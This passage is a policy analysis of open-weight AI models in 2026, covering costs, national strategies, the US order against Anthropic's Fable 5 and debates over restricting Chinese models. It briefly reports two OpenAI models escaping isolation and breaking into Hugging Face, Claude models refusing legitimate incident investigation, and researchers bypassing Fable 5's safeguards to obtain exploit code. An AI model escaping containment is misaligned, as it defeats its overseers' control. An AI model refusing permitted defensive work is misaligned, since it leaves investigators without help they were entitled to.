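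A startup that needs one of the most capable open models would face a wider price gap. Mozilla found that in the summer of 2026 these models cost 30% to 60% as much as slightly better closed ones, so switching to a closed model would multiply the startup's bill by 1.7 to 3.3.

The bill also depends on caching. Most of the text an agent sends is text it has sent before, and providers charge less for text they have stored. Compared with a cached input token on OpenRouter, an uncached one costs nearly 8 times as much and an output token costs 28 times as much. If 90% of the startup's tokens come from the cache, 9% are new input and 1% are output, then 100 tokens cost as much as 90 + 72 + 28 = 190 cached ones. With no cache, they cost as much as 792 + 28 = 820 cached ones. Switching to a supplier that caches badly could therefore quadruple the bill, whether or not its model is open.

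Staying with an open model does not guarantee a stable price either. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, the first increase Mozilla recorded for an open model. But other companies can host the same weights and charge less than the developer, which they can't do with a closed model unless its owner agrees.

Nagle and Yue estimate that losing open models would have cost the whole market $350 million to $1.23 billion in 2025, out of about $35 billion in spending. The cost would be higher today because usage has grown so much. The estimate leaves out fine-tuning and assumes that closed developers would not raise their prices. Nagle and Yue suspect that competition from open models keeps those prices down. If so, a restriction would also hurt people who have never used an open model, though few of them would be likely to lobby against it, for the reasons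 Olson gave.

None of these studies tracks the same users' switching costs over several years, which would be the best test for lock-in. The price gap per token has probably narrowed. Nagle and Yue's averages for summer 2025 were $0.23 per million tokens for open models and $1.86 for closed ones, a gap of $1.63. The estimate above gives a gap of about $0.43, though the methods differ, so the comparison is rough. But OpenRouter's traffic grew 25-fold in a year and shifted heavily towards open models, so the total saving from using them has almost certainly increased.

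### What users did when Meta fell behind

Meta's retreat from open models gives some idea of how users respond when a leading supplier cuts back. The ATOM Project found that Meta's Llama was the basis for nearly 50% of the new models developers adapted from existing ones in the autumn of 2024, but only 15% by August 2025, when Qwen had passed 40%. In November 2025 the project listed Meta among the companies contributing less than before, noting that Meta's priorities were changing and that it had been quiet since Llama 4.

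Developers mostly replaced Llama with another open model. In a16z's *From Code Search to AI Agents* (2026), Beyang Liu, chief technology officer of the coding company Sourcegraph, said he tested open coding models and found that every competitive one traced back to a Chinese lab. Aubakirova and colleagues also found that open models on OpenRouter tended to lose share to frequently updated ones when they stopped improving, and that new models could win substantial traffic within weeks. The researchers took this as a sign that switching was easy.

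The test is imperfect because much of Llama's decline came while Meta was still releasing models, as DeepSeek and Qwen overtook it. The figures on adapted models also count only new ones, so they don't show whether a company that fine-tuned Llama 3 in 2024 still runs it. Even so, Llama's users do not seem to have been locked in to one family of models.

Meta's case is fairly good evidence about a restriction on one group of suppliers, such as a ban on using Chinese models. Customers would probably move to American open models, though these are somewhat weaker than the best Chinese ones. The case is much less informative about a general limit on publication, because customers would then have no newer open model to move to.

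Llama's decline also prompted the ATOM Project, a campaign whose signatories include researchers at Stanford and Berkeley and executives at Hugging Face and Nvidia. They want the United States to maintain several laboratories that train open models, each with more than 10,000 advanced chips. Some of them would have commercial reasons to support open models whoever supplied them, but the campaign based its case on the loss of American leadership to Chinese developers. The signatories would presumably oppose a rule that reduced the supply of open models.

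### Research that needs weights

Some researchers cannot switch to an ordinary closed service at any price. Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model produces its output by examining and altering the calculations inside it. Some safety researchers fine-tune models to find out how easily the safeguards can be removed. Outsiders generally need the weights for this kind of work, because closed services mainly supply the output. Because these researchers have no closed substitute, the price of switching does not cap what they could lose from a limit on publishing weights.

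Researchers could probably do much of their work with older models. A researcher can develop a new way of tracing a model's calculations on a small model from 2024, and others can repeat the experiment because the weights do not change. Researchers also had reasons besides capability for adopting such models. According to The ATOM Project, the original LLaMA models became a standard partly because they came in sizes that fitted on popular chips. Limiting new releases would do little immediate harm to this kind of research.

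Research on new abilities would suffer sooner. For example, scientists can't study why recent models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test by using a model that doesn't react to such prompts. Researchers also choose stronger models for their performance. According to the ATOM Project, most research on one popular training method, in which a model learns from answers that a computer can check, used Qwen models because of their strong results in mathematics, coding and science. It is hard to say how much research needs newer models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes studies of open models' economic impact as limited, and the value of research is harder to measure than that of sales.

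Security work can also depend on open models. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Brookings recounts that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with Claude Opus and Fable, but these models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. Investigators made progress only after switching to a compressed version of GLM-5.2, a more permissive open model.

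If a rule limited the publication of open models, Hugging Face could keep using its copy of GLM-5.2. But defenders will want newer models as attacks improve, and a rule that blocked models from release because of their cyber abilities would withhold the ones most useful to defenders. Developers of closed models could make up for some of this loss by giving trusted investigators access with fewer safeguards.

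## Why have governments built national strategies on open models?

Most governments cannot afford to train a leading AI model from scratch, and many do not want to rely on a closed one that a foreign company or government could switch off. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that they are therefore likely to build on open models and adapt them to local languages and laws. The United States and China, which produce most of the leading models, also want other countries to build on theirs. A ministry with its own open-model programme could oppose a later restriction more effectively than most businesses.

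### What the official strategies promise

In America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the White House argued that open models had geostrategic value because they could become global standards in business and research. It left developers to choose between open and closed release but promised to support open models, for example by asking NTIA to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt them. A year earlier, NTIA had recommended only that the government monitor such models. The government had thus moved from permitting open models towards promoting them, which should create more defenders of open models if Pierson is right about policy feedback. But the plan had no budget of its own, and officials still considered restricting Chinese open models the following summer.

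China's State Council promised to support open-source AI communities in its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025. It called for projects with international influence and encouraged universities to give students credit for open-source work. US export controls also give China a practical reason to favour openness. They limit its supply of advanced chips, and the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, explains that Beijing compensates by letting developers around the world improve Chinese models. The government also presents AI as development aid. In July 2026 it offered developing countries 5,000 AI training and study places over five years, according to Human Rights in China (2026).

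The European Commission treats open models as a way to achieve technological sovereignty, which means not depending on foreign companies for essential technology. Its Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 encourages public bodies to buy European products, with a focus on open-source AI. The European Union also helps fund OpenEuroLLM, a group of universities, companies and computing centres that is training open models for European languages.

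None of these policies commits governments to making every future model open, so they could later restrict the most dangerous releases without abandoning their strategies. This would be harder for a government whose own public services depended on those releases.

### National models with foreign foundations

Several governments have launched national AI systems built on another country's weights. Singapore's national SEA-LION models are designed for Southeast Asian languages. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) point out in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that earlier versions used Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, but the national model now uses Alibaba's Qwen. They report that the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think and a model that Rio de Janeiro's city government published in June 2026 are also built on Qwen.

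In 2025, Malaysia launched what it called sovereign AI, a DeepSeek model running on Huawei chips. The government retracted the announcement within a day, amid pressure from the United States, according to legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026).

A government that adapts Qwen controls its own copy and can keep citizens' data on local servers, but it doesn't control the training of the next Qwen. How much this matters depends on what the government uses the model for. We can't tell from the launch of a national model whether hospitals or tax offices would struggle without it.

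### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could cut off access to a closed model overnight. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for cyber defence. On the evening of June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

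Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The concern came from a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model tested could reproduce the exploit. One of them was the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which the order did not cover and nobody could have recalled. If Anthropic is right, the marginal risk was very small, although the company had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion.

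On June 26 the government allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The public explanations suggest that Anthropic and the government negotiated a settlement. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable future models, report serious safeguard failures to them quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint testing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).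 It is unclear whether the filter would have been enough without the promises.

Legal doubts may also have encouraged officials to settle. Commerce had treated access to the models as an export, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether it is one. A customer who sends a prompt receives an answer, not the model's weights or code, and the department had previously classified cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. One company sued over the order on June 23, but Anthropic's account of the reversal does not mention the lawsuit.

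The government would have a stronger legal argument about weights because, according to the same essay, access to them probably counts as a release of technology. An export order might therefore stop a company from publishing a model. Once the weights were widely available, though, an exemption for published software would probably apply.

Neither Anthropic nor Lutnick attributed the reversal to pressure from users. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few businesses could have built much on it. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether dependence can defeat a restriction. It is better evidence that a government can easily undo a mistaken limit on a closed model. A government that mistakenly allows dangerous weights to be published cannot reverse its mistake in the same way.

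### Did the order raise demand for open models?

Many people expected the order to push customers towards open models. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that it led foreign governments and businesses to see dependence on American AI as a risk. Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 within days and promoted it as a model that nobody could withdraw. Gordon (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that Z.ai's shares rose by over 30% in one day.

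Graylin and Rosenwasser describe the GLM-5.2 and Rio de Janeiro announcements as responses to the order. The marketing may have been a response, but both models must have been nearly finished by June 12.

The best available figures show a smaller effect than the predictions implied. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a study on a personal website, tracked weekly traffic on OpenRouter. Anthropic's share of tokens fell from 20.7% in the week of the order to 17.6% two weeks later. Part of that fall reversed a rise when Fable 5 came out, since Anthropic had 19.1% the week before. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 rose from zero to 6.7%, but DeepSeek, MiniMax and Tencent lost share. The shares of the five Chinese developers in the study add up to 67.6% in the week of the order and 65.8% at the end of June. Z.ai therefore seems to have taken much of its new traffic from other Chinese developers.

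GLM-5.2 would probably have attracted customers without the order, because it was new, capable and cheap. Price differences were already large in June, when DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens and Fable 5 cost $50.

In August five Democratic senators warned that unpredictable American policy would drive customers to Chinese models. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, partly disagrees. He thinks businesses choose Chinese models mainly because they are cheap and easy to fine-tune, though he agrees that the administration's unpredictability makes the problem worse (quoted in Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*).

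Weekly traffic would not show a government's decision to change its long-term plans. The early signs of such decisions were mixed. The American defence contractor Palantir urged customers around the world to use open models to gain more control over their AI, but Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI, another closed American developer, to strengthen its cyber defences. The order may well have strengthened an existing trend towards open models, but the June figures do not show a large shift.

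### How deep does the dependence go?

Sharma argues that countries come to depend on the next release and on the chips, cloud services and trained engineers they need to run it, rather than on the weights they already have. She says Chinese companies give away the model to attract customers for the rest.

She compares this with the spread of Chinese telecommunications equipment. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in state credit to build a national network. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia lost so much bargaining power that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei. Such equipment can also be very expensive to remove once it is installed, as the United States found with Huawei.

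Sharma's evidence that the pattern is repeating comes from several parts of the AI industry:

- **Chips.** DeepSeek released a model in August 2025 that used a data format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. When its latest model came out in the spring of 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on their hardware on the first day.
- **Cloud services.** Alibaba uses Qwen to attract customers to its paid cloud business. Huawei opened a cloud region in Egypt and launched an Arabic language model with it.
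- **Licences.** Large companies that host Kimi K3 must negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot.
- **Skills.** Huawei has promised training for 300,000 Pakistanis and for another 150,000 people across sub-Saharan Africa.

Most of this evidence concerns what Chinese companies are offering, not how hard it would be for their customers to switch. A pledge to train 300,000 people does not mean they will learn only Huawei's tools, and an engineer who can fine-tune Qwen can probably learn to fine-tune Ergo. American companies run similar training schemes, and Meta's Llama licence also restricts some commercial users.

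Chinese models are also only weakly tied to Chinese hardware. Sharma acknowledges that engineers can move a Chinese model to American chips in days, and that African sovereign AI projects rely heavily on American cloud companies. A ministry that runs Qwen on an American cloud depends on Alibaba for its next model, but not for its computers. Replacing a national telephone network, by contrast, means removing equipment.

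Sharma herself calls the dependence shallow for now, because a ministry that could retrain on an American model next quarter can still choose its supplier. Singapore's national programme supports her view, as it has worked with Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Malaysia's quick retreat shows that Washington could still influence a government's choice of supplier, at least at launch.

Sharma warns about what happens if customised models, tools and trained engineers accumulate around Chinese models faster than countries can move them. Just Security reports that developers have made more than 200,000 models from Qwen, and that Chinese models account for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year. Like the earlier counts of downloads and adapted models, these figures measure popularity rather than dependence. A more useful measure, repeated every year, would be the time and staff needed to move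 the same national system to a different base model. If Singapore needed three months and a small team in 2026 but two years and a large team in 2030, Sharma's concern would look justified.

For now, few governments seem likely to resist a restriction just because switching would be too expensive. They may resist for other reasons, such as wanting to avoid relying on American companies. The June order was a recent example of the risk of that reliance.

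### Has China restricted its own best weights?

By early December 2026, China had not blocked foreigners from downloading its best open models, but it had begun to create a system of export controls that could do so.

On July 7, Reuters reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggests that Beijing wanted a power similar to Washington's control over dangerous systems such as Mythos. Later that month the Financial Times described a more specific idea, which would stop foreign users from downloading the most advanced weights but still let them use the models online, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

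The draft rules that followed on October 16 were much more favorable to open release. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's export control list. Under MOFCOM's Announcement No. 48 (2026), the controls would not cover technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. Companies had to register exports of the listed technologies immediately, while the public had until November 15 to comment on the draft.

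Xie and Huang (2026), in Xinhua's *Commerce Ministry Explains the Revised Export Catalogue*, set out how the ministry would treat different cases:

| Activity | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Open-source release of AI technology | Automatic licence or similar, with almost immediate approval |
| Use of a restricted model through an app, website or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Installing a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad | Within the controls |
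| Running a restricted model on the company's own cloud abroad | Eligible for an automatic licence |
| Exporting AI technology that generates and alters malicious code | Prohibited |
| Exporting AI-assisted technology for finding software vulnerabilities | Restricted |

Chinese developers kept publishing models after the draft appeared. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing. The weights of GLM-5.3, the top open model in Epoch AI's cyber ranking, were public by then. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4.

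An automatic licence still gives officials a point at which they could stop a release. They might also decide that a future general-purpose model writes malicious code well enough to count as prohibited technology, in which case automatic approval would not help its developer. Much depends on how the final rules define these categories, and the ministries do not appear to have published those rules by early December.

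The draft also bears on the "safe now, dangerous later" position, because it suggests that a government can promote open models and still prepare to restrict them. China has more invested in open models than almost any other country, yet its officials are preparing to prohibit exports of specific dangerous technologies while approving most open releases quickly. It will be harder for them to stop a popular Chinese company from publishing a model that its customers expect.

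### What would a Chinese limit do to countries that rely on these models?

If downloads were limited, Singapore and Rio de Janeiro could keep running their current systems but would not get better versions of Qwen. Bresnick describes the same problem for businesses such as DoorDash, which plans to use Chinese open models for routine work. A company that expects constant improvements might find that China has decided to stop supplying them.

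Countries could respond by moving to American open models. By Raschka's measure, the best American open model on December 3 was 84 days further behind the closed frontier than the best Chinese one. A government that switched would lose about three months of progress, as well as the time and money spent on retraining. This would be inconvenient for most public services but probably not disastrous.

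In July, China discussed keeping online access to its models, but governments that need local control would find it much harder to rely on that access. A hospital that uses an open model to keep patient records inside the country would gain little from a Chinese service that required it to send those records abroad. Restricting open models would also weaken China's argument that they help poorer countries develop, as Semafor notes.

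The effects would be more serious if the United States limited publication at the same time. Countries could then keep their old models, turn to a smaller supplier such as Mistral, or accept dependence on closed services. But joint limits would remove one of the main objections to an American restriction, that dangerous Chinese weights would remain available anyway. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China and the United States set up a dialogue on advanced AI in September 2026, so coordination is at least possible.

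If China alone restricted its open models, an American restriction could become politically harder. Governments that had lost their Chinese supplier would want American companies to keep publishing theirs, and American officials would have a chance to win those governments as customers.

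## What happened when Washington considered restricting Chinese open models in 2026?

The Trump administration discussed several restrictions on Chinese open-weight models after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, but American businesses could still download, host and use them in early December. By then, the government had ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and had tightened Chinese developers' access to advanced computing. Dependence on these models probably made a wider ban less attractive, but officials also had diplomatic and legal reasons for restraint, some of which predated Kimi K3.

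### From Kimi K3 to the November report

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, or July 17 by some accounts, and published its weights on July 27. The model beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tests, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. On July 20 The Wall Street Journal reported that the administration was weighing limits on Americans' access to open models, particularly Chinese ones. The measures in that report were trade block-lists, security warnings and a possible executive order, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible*. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, described the discussions as a revival of an earlier push for a ban, this time because of cybersecurity.

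The main block-list is the Commerce Department's Entity List, which limits what American companies may export to the firms on it. A listing would have made it harder for Moonshot to buy American technology, but it would not have stopped an American bank from running Kimi K3. Z.ai was already on the list under its other name, Zhipu, when Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 model to investigate the July break-in.

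The executive order would have affected users much more. Sharma reports that officials considered making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Companies such as Together AI would probably have dropped the models to avoid that risk, and their customers would have lost access even though the weights remained online.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science chief, alleged that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, a practice called distillation, and had used Nvidia servers it was not allowed to have. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could "sanction" firms that steal American intellectual property. But a White House official told reporters that talk of a ban was "baseless speculation" and that nobody had seriously discussed a blanket ban. The denial does not rule out narrower measures, such as liability for hosts.

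Three months later, the government had taken none of the wider measures. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by October 15 it had neither put a Chinese open-model developer on the Entity List over distillation nor issued a comprehensive policy on distillation. Anthropic had introduced its own defences, which it said cut the reasoning text that outsiders could extract from its models by 90% to 99%. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, suggested that such defences could reduce the need for the government to intervene.

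Washington sanctioned Chinese companies in October after a case about the theft of Google's trade secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The sanctions were unrelated to open models.

In November the Commerce Department introduced a rule that could slow the release of new Chinese models. It covers some advanced computing outside China, which Chinese developers had used to get around the chip shortage at home. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November, may not appear until 2027, and that the wait between Moonshot's releases could grow from six months to a year or more. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* adds that American AI companies were clamping down on distillation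 at the same time.

| Measure | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding Moonshot or DeepSeek to the Entity List | Limit American exports to the company | No listing by mid-October, and apparently none since |
| Executive order on hosting | Make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models | Apparently no order |
| Sanctions over distillation | Restrict dealings with the developer | Apparently none |
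| Removal of DeepSeek from civilian agencies | Stop these agencies buying or using its products | In force |
| Defence Department ban on ten Chinese developers | Stop the department buying or using their models | In a Senate bill, not yet law |
| Rule on computing outside China | Make it harder for Chinese developers to train new models | Introduced in November |

The November rule affects American customers the way a limit on publication would. It delays the next Chinese model but lets them keep the current one, so it should provoke less resistance than an order to stop using Kimi K3.

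On November 20 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation. They had asked Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, for documents and briefings about the companies' use of Chinese models. The committees concluded that such models were already widely used across the American economy, though much of the use was hard to track. They compared the models with Huawei telecommunications equipment and DJI drones, two earlier Chinese products that the government restricted only after they had spread. The committees wrote that in each case the warning had come early and the response "far too late."

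### The startups' letters

On July 22, nearly 200 startups and other small technology companies in the newly formed Little Tech Association wrote to Trump, Kratsios and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The signatories, which included the startup investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton, asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban.

Suhail Doshi, founder of the startup Particle and a member of the association, predicted that a ban would mean "hundreds of companies that instantly die". The Next Web cites no survey or financial data for this claim. The association had only about 200 members, so Doshi was either talking about startups in general or predicting that nearly every company that signed would close. The letters are good evidence that startups feared a ban, but not of how many would have closed.

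Suppose, as a rough example, that a startup has monthly revenue of $100,000 and spends $30,000 on a leading Chinese model and $60,000 on everything else, leaving a profit of $10,000. Based on Mozilla's summer 2026 prices, switching to a slightly better closed model would multiply its model bill by 1.7 to 3.3, raising it to between $51,000 and $99,000. The startup would then lose $11,000 to $59,000 a month and might well fail unless it could raise its prices.

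If the startup instead spent only $3,000 on the model and $87,000 on everything else, its model bill would rise to between $5,100 and $9,900, and it would still make a profit of $3,100 to $7,900. Doshi's prediction therefore depends on how many startups spend a large part of their income on Chinese models, which nobody appears to have measured. Even those startups could limit the damage by switching to an American open model, if one was good enough for their work.

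The word "instantly" may be the better-founded part of the prediction. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that replacing products derived from a Chinese model can take months. A startup that had to switch overnight could lose customers before it finished testing the replacement, regardless of the replacement's price. A transition period would prevent much of this harm, so the argument is stronger against a sudden ban than against one that gives businesses a year to prepare.

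Doshi also predicted that startups would have to spend their money on Anthropic instead. The Next Web reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had pushed hardest for curbs on Chinese models, but that soon looked doubtful. OpenAI signed a letter against restrictions within days, and Anthropic's Amodei denied wanting a ban. He did want action against distillation and tighter limits on chips, which would hurt Chinese developers without forbidding Americans to use their models.

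As Olson's theory predicts, these small users lobbied through an association, but dependence on open models may not be why it existed. Y Combinator invests in startups, so a ban that raised their costs would reduce the value of its investments even if it had never run a Chinese model itself.

### Who signed "Open Weights and American AI Leadership"?

The larger letter appeared on July 24 with more than 20 signatories. Its most prominent backers were Nvidia and Microsoft, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by August 2, and Microsoft stopped adding names after the total passed 270.

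The signatories have quite different reasons to oppose restrictions. The full list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) can be sorted roughly by what each company sells:

| Main interest | Examples | What a ban on Chinese open models might do to them |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and hardware | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Dell | Reduce demand for machines that run open models |
| Cloud and hosting | Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave, Together AI, Fireworks AI | Remove popular models from their services |
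| Model development | Meta, OpenAI, Mistral, Reflection | Remove competitors, but set a precedent for limits on their own releases |
| Use of models in other products | DoorDash, Uber, Replit, Notion, Zendesk | Raise costs and force some to switch |
| Investment | Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst, Y Combinator | Reduce the value of startups that use open models |

Many signatories belong in more than one row. Amazon makes chips, rents out computers, publishes the open model Ergo and uses AI throughout its business. The list also includes security companies such as CrowdStrike and non-profit groups such as the Linux Foundation. Small companies that build AI products or sell tools for building them probably outnumber any other group.

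Few of the signatories are companies whose main business lies outside technology, and no hospital, university or conventional bank signed. Some of these organisations are probably among the most dependent users, so their absence supports the earlier warning that the amount of lobbying is a poor measure of dependence. Of the three companies the House committees questioned, only DoorDash signed under its own name.

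Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, argues that everyone who weighed in had a business interest in preventing a ban. Nvidia gains because customers need chips to run open models. It may need those customers more in future, since OpenAI and Anthropic are developing their own chips. Replit, which sells a platform for building software, benefits from cheaper models that it can customise. Michele Catasta, its president, said early tests had found Kimi K3 "pretty exceptional" at design and hoped Chinese models would push prices down.

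OpenAI's signature is harder to explain, because the company mainly sells closed models and a ban could have sent it new customers. Forlini suggests OpenAI feared letting the government decide which models anyone may offer. It had worked closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in late June, soon after the government had forced Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market. If Forlini is right, OpenAI signed to protect its freedom to release its own models, so its signature is very weak evidence about dependence on open ones.

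The letter does not mention China or Moonshot. The signatories argue for open weights in general, mostly by citing future benefits: wider access, more competition and customers who are not locked in to a single provider. They do not predict that any company would close. The startups argued from their existing reliance, but the biggest companies' case did not depend on anyone having already built on Kimi.

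The signatories also concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They acknowledge that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that a broad community of researchers can find and fix weaknesses. Amodei disagreed, writing that broad access seemed at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders.

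The letter's signatories leave some room for later limits. They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions", which suggests that a restriction might be appropriate later, and they favour protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". But they don't say which capabilities or kinds of harm would justify limiting publication. If officials must wait until a model has caused harm, its weights will already be public when they act. A company could sign this letter and still support restricting more capable models, but the letter doesn't commit it to do so.

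### Would a ban on downloads be lawful?

Sharma argues that an outright ban on downloads may be unlawful, and that this is why every restriction Congress has enacted applies to the government's own purchasing. Such a ban would probably face two legal challenges.

One would concern the president's powers. When presidents restrict foreign commerce without a new statute, they usually use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. In 1988 Congress exempted information and informational materials, such as books and films, and in 1994 it extended the exemption to these materials in any format. The president may not use the Act to block imports of exempt materials, even indirectly. In 2020 two federal courts relied on this exemption when they halted the first Trump administration's restrictions on the Chinese-owned video app TikTok.

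A company that wanted to keep downloading Kimi could argue that the model's weights are a file of numbers and therefore exempt as information. The government could reply that the weights are a working product, closer to software than to a book. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky under rules based on the same emergency powers, so officials evidently do not think the exemption covers all software. An order on hosting would raise similar questions because it might indirectly block the import of weights.

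The other challenge would come under the First Amendment, which protects people's right to receive information as well as their right to speak. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. Some courts have treated computer source code as speech. That argument is harder to make for weights, because programmers write source code partly for other people to read, while hardly anyone reads a model's billions of numbers. A researcher who studies or publishes modified weights would probably have a better claim than a delivery company that uses them to answer customers.

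Congress could avoid the first problem by passing a new law, since the exemption limits only the emergency powers, but that law would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Court relied mainly on how much data the app collected about Americans. The same reasoning might justify a ban on DeepSeek's own app, but it would be hard to apply to a model that an American hospital runs on its own server, because the hospital sends no data to DeepSeek.

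These legal doubts make a download ban risky, but they do not fully explain why the administration held back. In June, the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 despite serious questions about whether it had the authority to do so. Legal risk was also a much smaller obstacle to an Entity List designation, which restricts exports to a company and need not stop anyone from receiving its weights.

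### How far does dependence explain the outcome?

The administration was already reluctant to act against Chinese AI companies before Kimi K3. In June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List. The administration delayed the listings to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). American businesses could have kept using DeepSeek's weights after a listing, so their dependence on the model is a poor explanation for the delay. Diplomacy may well have held back action in July too, and the two governments set up their dialogue on AI in September.

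Washington had also considered a ban in 2025, when far fewer American businesses relied on Chinese models. Farrell (2026), in *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies*, reports that officials weighed a full ban on DeepSeek's app after millions of Americans had downloaded it. The government left the app available to the public, even though an app is easier to ban than weights. Years of business investment are therefore not necessary to deter a restriction.

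The speed of the response in July also makes it harder to attribute the opposition to dependence. Both letters appeared before Moonshot had published Kimi K3's weights, so no signatory could have built a system on its own copy of K3. Some signatories relied on earlier Chinese models, which a broad ban would have covered, and others wanted to use K3 in future, but Nvidia and the cloud companies had a reason to object from the start.

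Officials may also have held back because downloads are hard to police. Uko reports that open weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce. That is true of a student or a criminal who shares files privately, but much less true of DoorDash, which has lawyers and would presumably obey the law, or of a cloud company that lists its models in public. Making hosts liable could have removed Chinese models from much of the American market without policing individual downloads. Enforcement problems therefore suggest that a ban would not stop attackers, but they do less to explain why officials did not impose one on businesses.

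The profits of chip and cloud companies probably mattered, since these companies led the larger letter and have easy access to senior officials. But their influence has limits, since the Commerce Department introduced the November rule on computing outside China even though it threatens sales of the same chips and cloud services. The government seems to have been more willing to restrict what American companies sell to Chinese developers than what American customers get from those developers.

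We would expect that difference if dependence mattered, because limiting supplies to Moonshot doesn't immediately take anything away from its American customers. But the difference also has simpler explanations. Washington has controlled chip exports to China for years, so officials already had the legal powers and staff to tighten the rules, whereas a ban on using freely downloadable weights would have been new.

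The best evidence for dependence is in the House report. The committees found that companies were choosing Chinese models for their cost, customisation and strong performance, and that the United States lacked a competitive open alternative at the price and performance the market wanted. The first of the five headings in their recommendations was "Build the American Alternative", and the second was "Know What Is Running". Even these critics of Chinese AI seem to have thought that customers needed an alternative.

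By then, the committees had more evidence of danger than officials had in July. In September, an American AI developer had reported that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee estimated that removing the safeguards on Z.ai's model would cost a few thousand dollars. In late September and early October, an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean financial institutions.

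Washington still did not ban private use. Dependence might be the reason, but officials may also have accepted Amodei's point that a ban would do little to stop attackers.

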